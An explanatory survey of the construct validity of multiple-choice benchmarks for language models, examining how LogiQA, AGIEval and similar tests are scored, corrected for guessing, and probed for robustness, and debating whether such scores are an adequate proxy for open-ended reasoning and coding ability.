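# Construct validity of multiple-choice benchmarks for judging open-ended software and reasoning ability

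## What construct validity means and how multiple-choice tests score a model

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, which studies traits such as anxiety and intelligence that no one can observe directly. The same difficulty arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output shows whether it got a particular problem right, but people have to infer its "reasoning ability" or "skill at software", usually from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

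Many benchmarks are multiple-choice. Each question lists several options, one correct and the rest distractors, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Other benchmarks set programming tasks and mark each one pass or fail. Much of the work people want language models to do takes a different form. An agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files and run programs, has no list of options to choose from. Some researchers think the scores are still a good enough proxy for open-ended ability. Others would have models write their own answers, repair the multiple-choice format, or count only tasks that models actually carry out. Judging between these positions requires understanding what validity means and what a multiple-choice score records.

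### Constructs and what gets in the way of measuring them

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It addresses cases where the tester has no fully adequate measure of the attribute to check the test against. An employer who uses a block-manipulation test to predict job performance needs only to correlate the two, but a psychologist who claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety has to defend that interpretation against rival ones.

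Their worked example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since an ambitious student would sweat too. Other correlations favor anxiety. The scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against ambition.

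The result of such an inquiry is a matter of degree. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl take 36% as a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. That puts the relevant part somewhere between 36% and 84%.

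They also discuss coaching. A higher score after coaching is a sign of poor validity only if the pupil's schoolwork hasn't improved too. Language models can be coached in a similar way. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes practitioners who tuned models to the exact formatting of a public leaderboard, including its separator tokens, instead of improving the abilities the leaderboard was meant to measure.

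Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not the test itself, so the same benchmark can support a modest claim but fail to support a broader one. He named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and omits important parts of the construct. For example, a coding test made up of short, self-contained functions omits most of what software engineers do. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects scores, and Messick lists guessing among the causes. A rigid answer format may lower the score of a model that solved the problem, while a correct option that is conspicuously longer than the distractors may raise the score of one that did not.

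Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment, and he conceded that the line between relevant and irrelevant is contentious. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might distort scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had written into their standards. Similarly, ruling out wrong options is both a reasonable way to solve a problem and a test-taking trick, so whether it counts as relevant depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

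Evidence for validity comes in several kinds:

- Content: the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct.
- Ecological: the tasks resemble the settings in which people will use the model.
- Convergent: scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same construct.
- Discriminant: scores do not simply follow tests of different constructs.
- Predictive: scores forecast later performance on something that people care about.

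Convergent evidence is easy to find for language models but discriminant evidence is hard to find, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks can therefore agree closely across models of different sizes without measuring the same thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied psychologists' standard statistical models to results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant "ability" they extracted appeared to be a stand-in for model size.

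### The chain from phenomenon to claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into four linked parts: a phenomenon (their word for the construct), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon that the score supports.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, as their example for reasoning. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. They judge it generally valid for a claim about grade-school mathematics questions, but they find weaknesses. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score doesn't distinguish errors in these from errors in reasoning. Models have also done markedly worse on a fresh set of similar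 questions, which suggests that training data had included some of the originals. Extending the claim from "solves these word problems" to "reasons logically" requires further justification, which nobody has supplied.

HumanEval is a similar example from coding, where the phenomenon is the ability to write programs. The task is to write a short function from a description, and the metric is the share of functions that pass the accompanying unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected result. The usual claim is that a model with a higher score programs better. The set has only 164 problems, so at a score of 80% the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Biderman and colleagues complain that practitioners tout small gains on it that might vanish if someone sampled the model's answers again. More problems would fix this, but the task would still be narrow, since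 a programmer at work seldom receives a complete description of one isolated function. The same chain from phenomenon to claim applies to LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, and SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software projects.

Bean and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks to assess their validity along this chain. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 articles, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each.

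Of the benchmarks reviewed, 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, and 18.5% used it exclusively. For free response, the figures were 46.4% and 17.8%. Most benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching for scoring, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

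Pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 articles reached an average agreement of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few points between two percentages means little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that industrial laboratories released without going through a conference, and it counts each benchmark once, regardless of how widely the industry quotes it. Still, these limits are unlikely to explain why only 53.4% of the articles offered any argument for validity, which is a minimal requirement.

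### How a model receives a multiple-choice question

A person answers a multiple-choice question by marking a box, but with a language model the tester has to use one of several conventions to decide what counts as the model's answer.

The simplest scoring method is to have the model pick a letter. The prompt contains the question, the options labeled A to D, and a final line reading "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then compares the probabilities of the four letters and records the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

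A different method, the cloze form, compares the likelihoods of the answers themselves. The prompt has only the question and "Answer:", so the model never sees the options side by side. The software then does the following:

1. It appends the text of one option to the prompt.
2. It reads off the probability of each token of that option, given everything before it.
3. It adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, which gives the log-likelihood of the whole option.
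4. It repeats this for every option and takes the highest total as the model's answer.

For a prompt x and an option made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the option's total log-probability is log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

The total log-likelihood favours short options, because each additional token lowers it. For example, a two-token option with a probability of 0.5 per token has a likelihood of 0.25, while a four-token option with a probability of 0.6 per token has a likelihood of about 0.13. The short option is chosen, even though the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the long one. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens reverses the result (−0.69 per token for the short option against −0.51 for the long one). Biderman and colleagues describe versions that divide by tokens or by bytes, and another that subtracts the option's log-likelihood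 without the question, so that stock phrases gain no advantage. A hybrid form shows the options in the prompt but still compares the likelihoods of their full texts.

These choices can matter more than the difference between two models. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of science exam questions. Nearly all the questions have four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

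| Model | Comparing likelihoods (cloze) | Picking a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze form and 26.5% when it had to pick a letter. It evidently had the knowledge but, judging by its outputs, could not follow the lettered format. This is a very clear case of construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested.

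All five are old models, and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, confirm that the lettered form becomes more informative as models grow. The problem persists for small models early in training. They scored six Norwegian models of two billion parameters, identical except for their training text, under two plausible set-ups, which ranked the models in largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6). The set-ups differed in five respects, so the reversal can't be attributed to the question format alone. But a developer who used only one of them to choose training data would not have known that the other gave a largely opposite ranking.

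In the remaining convention, the model sees the question and the options, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a letter, which software extracts from the text. This suits reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. It is also often the only method available, because many companies do not let outsiders see token probabilities. For *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, those probabilities were unavailable from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models. Some benchmarks therefore score different models in different ways. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, compares likelihoods for models with downloadable weights and uses generated text for closed ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses the cloze form for models without instruction training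 and generated answers for the rest. When two models are scored in different ways, the gap between their scores is partly due to the difference in method.

Scoring software can misread a model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which software that looks only at the first token records as A. Software that reads the whole reply needs a rule for finding the final letter, and in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), two such rules disagreed on replies with a chain of thought. Biderman and colleagues note that unless the testers publish their extraction code, an outsider cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one in an unexpected format.

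Failures are harder to see when software compares probabilities, because it always returns a result. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed small open models a short note and a quoted reading-comprehension question, then asked how many of 100 readers of the note would answer that question correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the software compared the probabilities of those five numbers. In 118 of 120 trials with one model, the most probable next token was a letter from A to D, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. Together, the five numbers typically had about a thousand-trillionth of the probability. The software rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and reported a forecast. In a further experiment with three models, such forecasts were on average no better than chance at distinguishing readers who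 answered correctly from those who didn't. When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts became somewhat informative. This case is extreme because ordinary exam prompts don't contain two competing instructions, but the software discards everything outside the permitted options on those prompts too.

### Correcting for guesses

Whatever the convention, a model that knows nothing will get some questions right. The standard way to allow for this supposes that the model either solves a question or guesses blindly. Let p be the share of questions it solves and k the number of options. It gets all the solved questions right, and one in k of the others, so its expected accuracy A is

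A = p + (1 − p)/k.

Solving for p gives the chance-corrected score:

p = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

If a model scores 60% on questions with four options, then p = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47%. Out of 100 questions, the model solves 47, guesses at the other 53 and gets about 13 of them right, for a total of 60. With ten options, the same 60% would correspond to about 56% solved.

Exam boards have long used the same idea, called formula scoring. Frary's 1988 teaching module *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. Blind guessing among four options produces three wrong answers for every right one, so 40 wrong answers imply about 13 lucky guesses. Subtracting those 13 from the 60 right answers gives 47 again.

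If every question has the same number of options, the correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged and only widens the gaps between them, by a third with four options. It matters more when a benchmark mixes formats. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, explains that half marks are chance level on an item made up of true-or-false judgements but well above chance on four-option questions. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests the understanding of audiovisual art, applies the correction question by question. With four options, a correct answer counts 1 and a wrong answer counts minus one third, so blind guessing averages zero. Used this way, the correction only sets the zero point of the scale and needs no theory of how the model arrived at its answers.

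Reading p as the share of questions solved requires the stronger assumption that a model has no partial knowledge and is equally likely to choose any of the distractors when it has not solved the question. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary describes instructions that allow for partial knowledge, under which examinees should leave a question blank if they would be guessing among all the options, but should guess if they are merely unsure. A language model whose answer is the most probable option never leaves a blank, so its score includes both kinds of guess.

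The error can be large. Suppose a model solves only 20% of the questions, but on each of the others can rule out two of the four options and has an even chance of picking the right one from the remaining two. Its accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5, or 60%, and the formula gives 47% solved instead of 20%. Tempting distractors can cause the opposite error. If the question-writers have anticipated the likely mistakes so well that the model never gets an unsolved question right by luck, then 60% accuracy means 60% solved, and the formula's 47% is too low. Because accuracy is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires evidence about how the model chose its answers.

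## What LogiQA and AGIEval ask, and what their scores can show

LogiQA and AGIEval test language models with questions that examiners wrote for people. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) designed *LogiQA* to test deduction from facts given in a passage, so that neither general knowledge nor word matching would help a model much. They took their questions from China's national civil service examination, which tests applicants' critical thinking and problem solving.

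Liu, Cui and colleagues collected 13,918 questions with answers from the examination's official website. They removed duplicates and any question that did not have exactly four options, contained an image or a table, or required the candidate to sort sentences or look at an underlined phrase. This left 8,678 questions. Five professional English speakers translated these, and three proofreaders sent back the translations they rejected. The team then sorted the test questions by the kind of deduction they need, such as reasoning about "all" and "some" (30.8% of questions) or from "if" statements (27.6%). Their paper lists 867 test questions, but *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) and AGIEval both use 651, so an early LogiQA score and a later one may not cover the same questions.

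### A LogiQA question worked through

In one of the published questions, a company has to pick a team of four from three women (A, B and C) and five men (D, E, F, X and Y). The team must include both women and men. D and A cannot serve together, and neither can B and C. If Y is on the team, F is not. The test-taker must choose the answer option that follows if D is on the team.

1. If F is on the team, so is Y.
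2. If E is on the team, so is X.
3. Either Y or X is on the team.
4. Either B or C is on the team.

Since D is on the team, A is not. The team needs a woman, and only B and C are left. They cannot serve together, so exactly one of them is on the team, which makes option 4 correct. The two remaining places go to any two of E, F, X and Y except F and Y together. That leaves five pairs of men, each of which can serve with either B or C, so there are ten possible teams.

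With the options given, the solver doesn't have to decide what to deduce. If the question only asked what follows from D's selection, it would have several good answers, including "A is out" and a list of the ten teams. The options also let the solver skip the deduction. The team of B, D, E and F satisfies every rule, and it refutes option 1 (F is there without Y), option 2 (E is there without X) and option 3 (neither Y nor X is there). A solver who finds this team can pick option 4 without proving it. A solver who makes less effort might notice that option 1 contradicts the last rule and that no rule mentions E or X, which makes options 2 and 3 look unlikely.

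Finding a counterexample is sound reasoning, but it settles the question only because the examiners guarantee that one option is right. A real manager assembling this team would have no such guarantee, and would have to collect the rules, notice if one was missing, and name four people.

Other questions depend more on the guarantee. One passage states that a country can bring its education to a new stage only if the government strengthens basic education, and that it needs a strong educational enterprise to stand out among nations. According to the answer key, it follows that the country should strengthen basic education to stand out. Strictly, this follows only if a strong educational enterprise requires reaching the new stage, which the passage doesn't state. The keyed answer is still clearly the best of the four, because the others introduce teachers' salaries, teachers' degrees and the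 priorities of society as a whole. If a model had to write its own answer, it would be reasonable for that answer to point out the gap in the argument.

### The first results and the check for bias

The scores Liu, Cui and colleagues reported in 2020 are now only of historical interest, but how they obtained them still matters because later work reuses their human figures. A rule that picks the option with the most words in common with the passage and question scored 28.37%, little better than random guessing. The best model, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 35.31% after training on LogiQA's training questions. Three postgraduate students averaged 86% on a sample of 500 questions.

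The paper also gives a human "ceiling" of 95%, which counts a question as solved if any of the three students got it right. This rule is generous, since three people guessing blindly would reach about 58% (1 − 0.75³). The 5% of questions that all three students missed may include mistranslations and wrong answer keys as well as hard problems.

Liu, Cui and colleagues tested RoBERTa with parts of the question missing to find out whether the options gave away the answers. Its accuracy fell to 28.92% without the passage, and they concluded that the dataset had no strong bias. But guessing would score 25%, so RoBERTa was still 3.9 points above chance without the passage, more than a third of its 10.3-point margin with the full question.

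The check could detect only the cues that RoBERTa was able to use. RoBERTa barely beat guessing even when given the whole question, so it was poorly suited to finding subtle giveaways, and a stronger model might find many more. Because RoBERTa scored each option separately, the check could not show what a model gains by comparing options. It also could not show whether a model given the full question deduces the answer or eliminates the distractors. Later models may also have seen the questions during training, which no test on RoBERTa could have revealed.

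*ReClor* (2020), a similar dataset, contains 6,138 questions, 91% of them from real sittings of the GMAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) explains that ReClor's makers put the questions that can be solved from the answer options alone into an "easy" test set and the rest into a "hard" one. The split depends on what models of the time could do, so it has the same weakness as LogiQA's check, but it does give a separate score for questions those models could not solve that way.

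### What AGIEval includes and what it claims

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) includes LogiQA in a collection of 8,062 questions in 20 tasks. The questions come from the Gaokao (China's college entrance examination), the SAT (its American counterpart), the LSAT, the GRE and GMAT, American mathematics competitions, China's qualification exam for lawyers, and its civil service examination. LogiQA supplies the civil service questions, 651 in English and 651 in Chinese.

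About six in seven of the questions are multiple-choice and are scored by accuracy. The rest, from the mathematics competitions and part of the Gaokao mathematics paper, are fill-in-the-blank questions with short answers. The software compares each answer with the reference answer, either requiring an exact match or giving partial credit for overlap.

Zhong and colleagues removed every question that requires a marker's judgment, because scoring the answers consistently would have required human experts. This made the benchmark easy to run and reproduce, but it left out the parts of the exams in which candidates write at length. The paper describes the GMAT as a test of analytical writing and integrated reasoning, among other skills, yet the GMAT and GRE together contribute only 254 algebra word problems. Zhong and colleagues also expect the civil service questions to show how far models could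 contribute to policy-making and public services, although those questions are LogiQA's short logic problems. Scores on them are reasonable evidence of how well a model solves short logic problems but very weak evidence of how well it could contribute to policy-making, a limitation known as construct underrepresentation.

The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4 surpassed average human performance on the SAT, the LSAT and mathematics competitions. It scored 95% on SAT mathematics and 92.5% on Gaokao English. The human figures are only approximate. For the SAT, LSAT and Gaokao, Zhong and colleagues rescaled the scores of an average and a top-1% candidate to a maximum of 100, and they warn that the results do not represent the full range of test-takers' skills. They give the average LSAT candidate the same 56% on all three sections. GPT-4, without worked examples, scored 85.9% on reading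 comprehension and 80.6% on logical reasoning, but only 35.2% on analytical reasoning.

For LogiQA, the results table lists 95% as "top" human performance. This is the ceiling from the 2020 paper, which combined three students' results, so it isn't any one person's score. GPT-4 scored well below even the students' average of 86%. On the English questions, it scored 49.3%, or 57.8% when it reasoned before answering, or 63.9% after seeing worked examples.

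### Whether an exam keeps its meaning for a model

Zhong and colleagues chose official exams because millions of people take them and institutions accept the results as a standard of ability. These exams have an advantage over puzzles that researchers invent for machines, because professional examiners have worked to make the questions clear and the distractors tempting. However, the evidence that the exams work comes from people. Universities rely on admission tests because applicants who do well on them tend to do well in their courses, and people who have the skills an exam tests usually have the skills it leaves out. A language model's score may not predict its performance on other work in the same way, and the model may have the tested skills without the others.

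Zhong and colleagues gave the models AGIEval's SAT reading questions without the passages. GPT-4 still got 51.0% right, and 63.6% when it first saw worked examples. The average candidate, who has the passages, gets 66%. A person's score near 64% on this section is a sign that they read and understood the passages, but the same score is not good evidence that GPT-4 can do so, since it scored about that without them. GPT-4 may have relied on cues in the options, general knowledge or memories of published tests, and the experiment does not separate these. When it had to reason step by step without worked examples, its score fell to 25.2%, about what guessing would give.

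Memorization is a particular concern with published exams. In the conference version of the paper, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's scores on full sets of Gaokao questions with its scores on questions from 2022, which came after its training data ended. Geography fell from 76.9% to 73%, and chemistry from 51.7% to 42.2%. Biology rose slightly and physics did not change. This suggests that memorization did not produce most of the Gaokao scores, although the four sets of new questions had only 20 to 64 items each. The comparison does not test for memorization of LogiQA, which has been public since 2020, or of the LSAT questions, which date from 1991 to 2016.

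*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also compared people and models, using exam statistics to check whether the same questions were hard for both. Six of seven model answers were correct at a difficulty level where only 18% of people had been right, but none of seven was correct at a level where 63% of people had been right. Seven answers per level is very weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, we can't predict which questions a model will get right from its total score the way we can for a person.

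### What a correct pick shows

Zhong and colleagues had experts read ChatGPT's written reasoning for 100 wrong answers in each task. The experts found that ChatGPT often ignored a premise or confused a sufficient condition with a necessary one. Because the sample included only wrong answers, their analysis can't show how often poor reasoning led to a correct answer. Three other groups have tested the reasoning behind correct answers by changing the question or asking a follow-up.

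The mildest changes leave the problem as it was. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran nine open models on seven English parts of AGIEval, a total of 2,340 questions, including the 651 from LogiQA. They tried ten wordings of the instructions. In a separate test they kept the wording fixed and moved the correct answer, placing it at A in every question, then at B, and so on. Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of pairs of runs in which a model gave the same answer to a question. The table shows results for five of the models when the correct answer was moved.

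| Model | Lowest and highest accuracy | Same answer in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 75.3–77.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 72.1–74.7% | 82.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 66.8–68.8% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 53.8–58.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 35.9–65.1% | 61.2% |

When the options were reordered, Mistral Large's accuracy hardly changed, but its answer changed in 22% of pairs. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, or the model switched from one wrong answer to another. A model that had worked out the answer would have chosen it regardless of its position.

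Changing the instructions affected the scores more. One wording lowered every model's accuracy so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It required a single-letter reply, and accuracy probably fell because the models had no room to reason. Among the other nine wordings, the gap between a model's best and worst scores on AGIEval ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 points. However, consistency alone doesn't show ability. When only the random seed changed, the small Qwen-2 7B gave the same answer 95.8% of the time, but only 56.2% of its answers were correct.

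Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, made a harsher change. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other options is correct", so a model had to rule out all three distractors. GPT-4 fell from 43.2% to 10.1% on LogiQA and from 87.4% to 14.5% on ReClor. Both results are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so GPT-4 chose the distractors more often than chance. This fits the suggestion in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a model may pick the option that seems least wrong without having found one that is distinctly right.

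There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Bao and colleagues told the models that they could say there was no correct answer, but asked for only a letter, so a model that said so in words may have been marked wrong. Shuffling the options also had inconsistent effects. It raised GPT-4's score on LogiQA by almost ten points but halved its score, to about chance level, on LogiQA 2.0, an expanded version from 2023. Bao and colleagues considered LogiQA 2.0 too recent for the model to have memorized, so memorized answer positions don't explain the drop.

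With both changes in place, GPT-4 scored 16.9% on LogiQA. Adding logically equivalent restatements of the passage and the options to the prompt raised the score to 55.1%, recovering most of the lost accuracy. The model may have been able to reason about the options once their logic was explicit. But only options that the software could rephrase had restatements, so the "none" option may have stood out for lacking one. The basic effect isn't limited to GPT-4 or this test setup. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and found that performance dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

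Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, asked models for the reasons behind the right answer. They started with 1,200 ReClor questions and proceeded as follows:

1. Crowdworkers wrote one sentence for each option explaining why it was right or wrong.
2. Other workers tried to match each explanation to its option, and Kawabata and Sugawara dropped the explanations that did not match.
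3. A language model wrote follow-up questions such as "What evidence is there that the argument does not make this mistake?", with the explanations as the options.
4. Three more workers answered each follow-up question, to make sure that people could.

This produced 3,003 follow-up questions to 943 ReClor questions. Of the models, Llama 2 70B did best on the original questions, with 80.3% against 91.5% for people. On follow-ups about why the right option was right, it scored 90.0%, close to the human 93.0%. On follow-ups about why a wrong option was wrong, it scored only 49.4%. The best model result on these under the standard test conditions was 59.1%, and people scored 78.9%.

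The negative wording of those questions was only part of the difficulty. In a further test without follow-up questions, the model InstructGPT had to match an explanation to an option. It succeeded for 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones. When it was given explanations of why the wrong options were wrong, its accuracy on the original questions fell from 72.2% to 66.0%.

Kawabata and Sugawara also report how often a model got a question and all its follow-ups right: 18.2% at best, compared with 52.9% for people. The models' figure is low mostly because the measure requires several correct answers at once. InstructGPT got 71.8% of the original questions and 65.3% of the follow-ups right, and with about three follow-ups per question, independent successes at those rates would produce nearly the same 18%. The gap between the models' results on right and wrong options is better evidence.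 It shows that a correct pick was a poor sign that these models could explain what was wrong with the alternatives, which matters in any task where someone has to reject a plausible but mistaken plan. The follow-ups are themselves multiple-choice, though, and Kawabata and Sugawara tested no reasoning models.

### Newer tests of the same ability

Liu, Ding and colleagues note that by 2025 reasoning models scored very highly on older logic benchmarks, and that developers had even trained models on LogiQA and ReClor. Their replacement, LogiEval, has 6,235 questions from the Chinese civil service examination, the LSAT, the GMAT, Indian banking and management exams, and aptitude tests. It keeps each question in its original language and covers ten formats, with two to six answer options.

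Seven reasoning models from early 2025 all scored between 78.7% and 81.4% overall, but their results varied widely by format. On four-option questions about arguments, the type closest to LogiQA and ReClor, they scored 81–90%, while people scored 85.2%. On syllogisms they scored between 51.9% and 73.5%. Grok 3 scored 88% on arguments, one of the two highest scores after o4-mini's, but 51.9% on syllogisms, the lowest of the seven. Judging it by its argument score alone would badly overestimate its grasp of "all", "some" and "none".

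To make a harder test, Liu, Ding and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, three times on each question and kept the 1,617 that it mostly got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 80.8% on the full benchmark but 38.0% on this subset, and only 16.0% on its syllogisms. Liu, Ding and colleagues conclude that models of all sizes share fundamental bottlenecks in reasoning. That is possible, but selecting questions that a model got wrong also selects those with wrong or debatable answer keys, on which a good reasoner will be marked wrong every time. This matters most for the largest group in the subset, 982 questions about whether a statement follows from a text. Gemini scored 28.0% on this group, whereas guessing would earn about a third, since most of LogiEval's questions have three options. A score below chance could come from questions that mislead every model or from faulty keys,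 and only rechecking the keys could show which.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) avoids doubtful answer keys by generating its questions. It also objects to relying on a single accuracy figure, citing Chung and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-3.5 scored higher on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. In Jiang and Zhai's view, a model has a competence only if it applies the same rule correctly to problems of any size and in any equivalent wording.

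Their test applies one very simple rule to people standing in a line. The prompt gives statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in scrambled order and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The line ranges from 4 to 1,024 people. Each problem is paired with a reworded version that means the same thing, for instance "Bob is behind Amy", and the model has to get both right. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" reduced its average accuracy on the original problems across all sizes from 93.1% to 70.9%.

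Reasoning before answering removed most of these failures. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got 99.9% of the original problems and 99.4% of the reworded ones right, averaged over lines of up to 1,024 people. On a separate set with 2,048 people, which was also presented differently, it got 94.0% of the originals and 65.0% of the reworded versions right.

A model can pass this test without following a long chain of inferences, because a person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to tell which end it is. The failures are still informative, since even this shortcut should work equally well in both wordings. Other recent work finds similar lapses in other kinds of logic problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, report that even strong models often change their predictions when a problem is restated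 in a logically equivalent form. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that when the logical operators in a problem (the "ands", "ors" and "nots") are edited, models of every size and family sometimes follow the consequences but often don't.

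## The case that multiple-choice scores are a good enough proxy

Defenders of multiple-choice benchmarks can accept most of the criticisms of LogiQA and AGIEval and still argue that a test only has to predict performance, like the block-manipulation test in Cronbach and Meehl's example. It doesn't have to resemble the work it stands in for. A multiple-choice test would be good enough for judging open-ended ability if the models that score higher on it also reason better and write better software. Researchers can check this by comparing scores, and multiple-choice scores cost very little to collect.

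### Cheap and repeatable grading

Software grades a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, so nobody has to judge how good the answer is. Written answers often need a human grader, who is expensive, or a second model, which may be biased. Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that models acting as judges favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a sample of human-graded answers. But when the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the size of that sample would.

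Easy grading also makes long tests practical. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so at a score of 80% its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for HumanEval.

Some evidence suggests that multiple-choice rankings are easier to reproduce. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with those from HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results. The two sets agreed strongly on multiple-choice benchmarks. On four benchmarks where models wrote out a label and the software required an exact match, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the new ones did not. The comparison covered just three models, so the figure is very rough. Multiple-choice scores can also depend heavily on the scoring convention, but a tester who publishes the convention and the code can expect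 others to get the same scores.

### Rankings instead of levels

Someone choosing a model mostly needs to know which one is better, and a test can rank models correctly even if its percentages mean little. Hardt bases this argument on the history of image recognition. For nearly a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The models that did best on it also did best on many other image collections, although their accuracy varied. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, out of noisy material from the web. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that "model rankings—rather than model evaluations—are the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

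Hardt doesn't claim that this stability extends to language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but developers of language models choose their own training text, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more questions like those in the benchmark.

Combining many tests into one ranking causes another problem, because adding other models can change which of two models ranks higher. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt compare tests to voters and models to candidates, and apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, so A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). Now add two models that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2, and B takes the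 lead even though neither model's answers have changed. They found that the more diverse the tests are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

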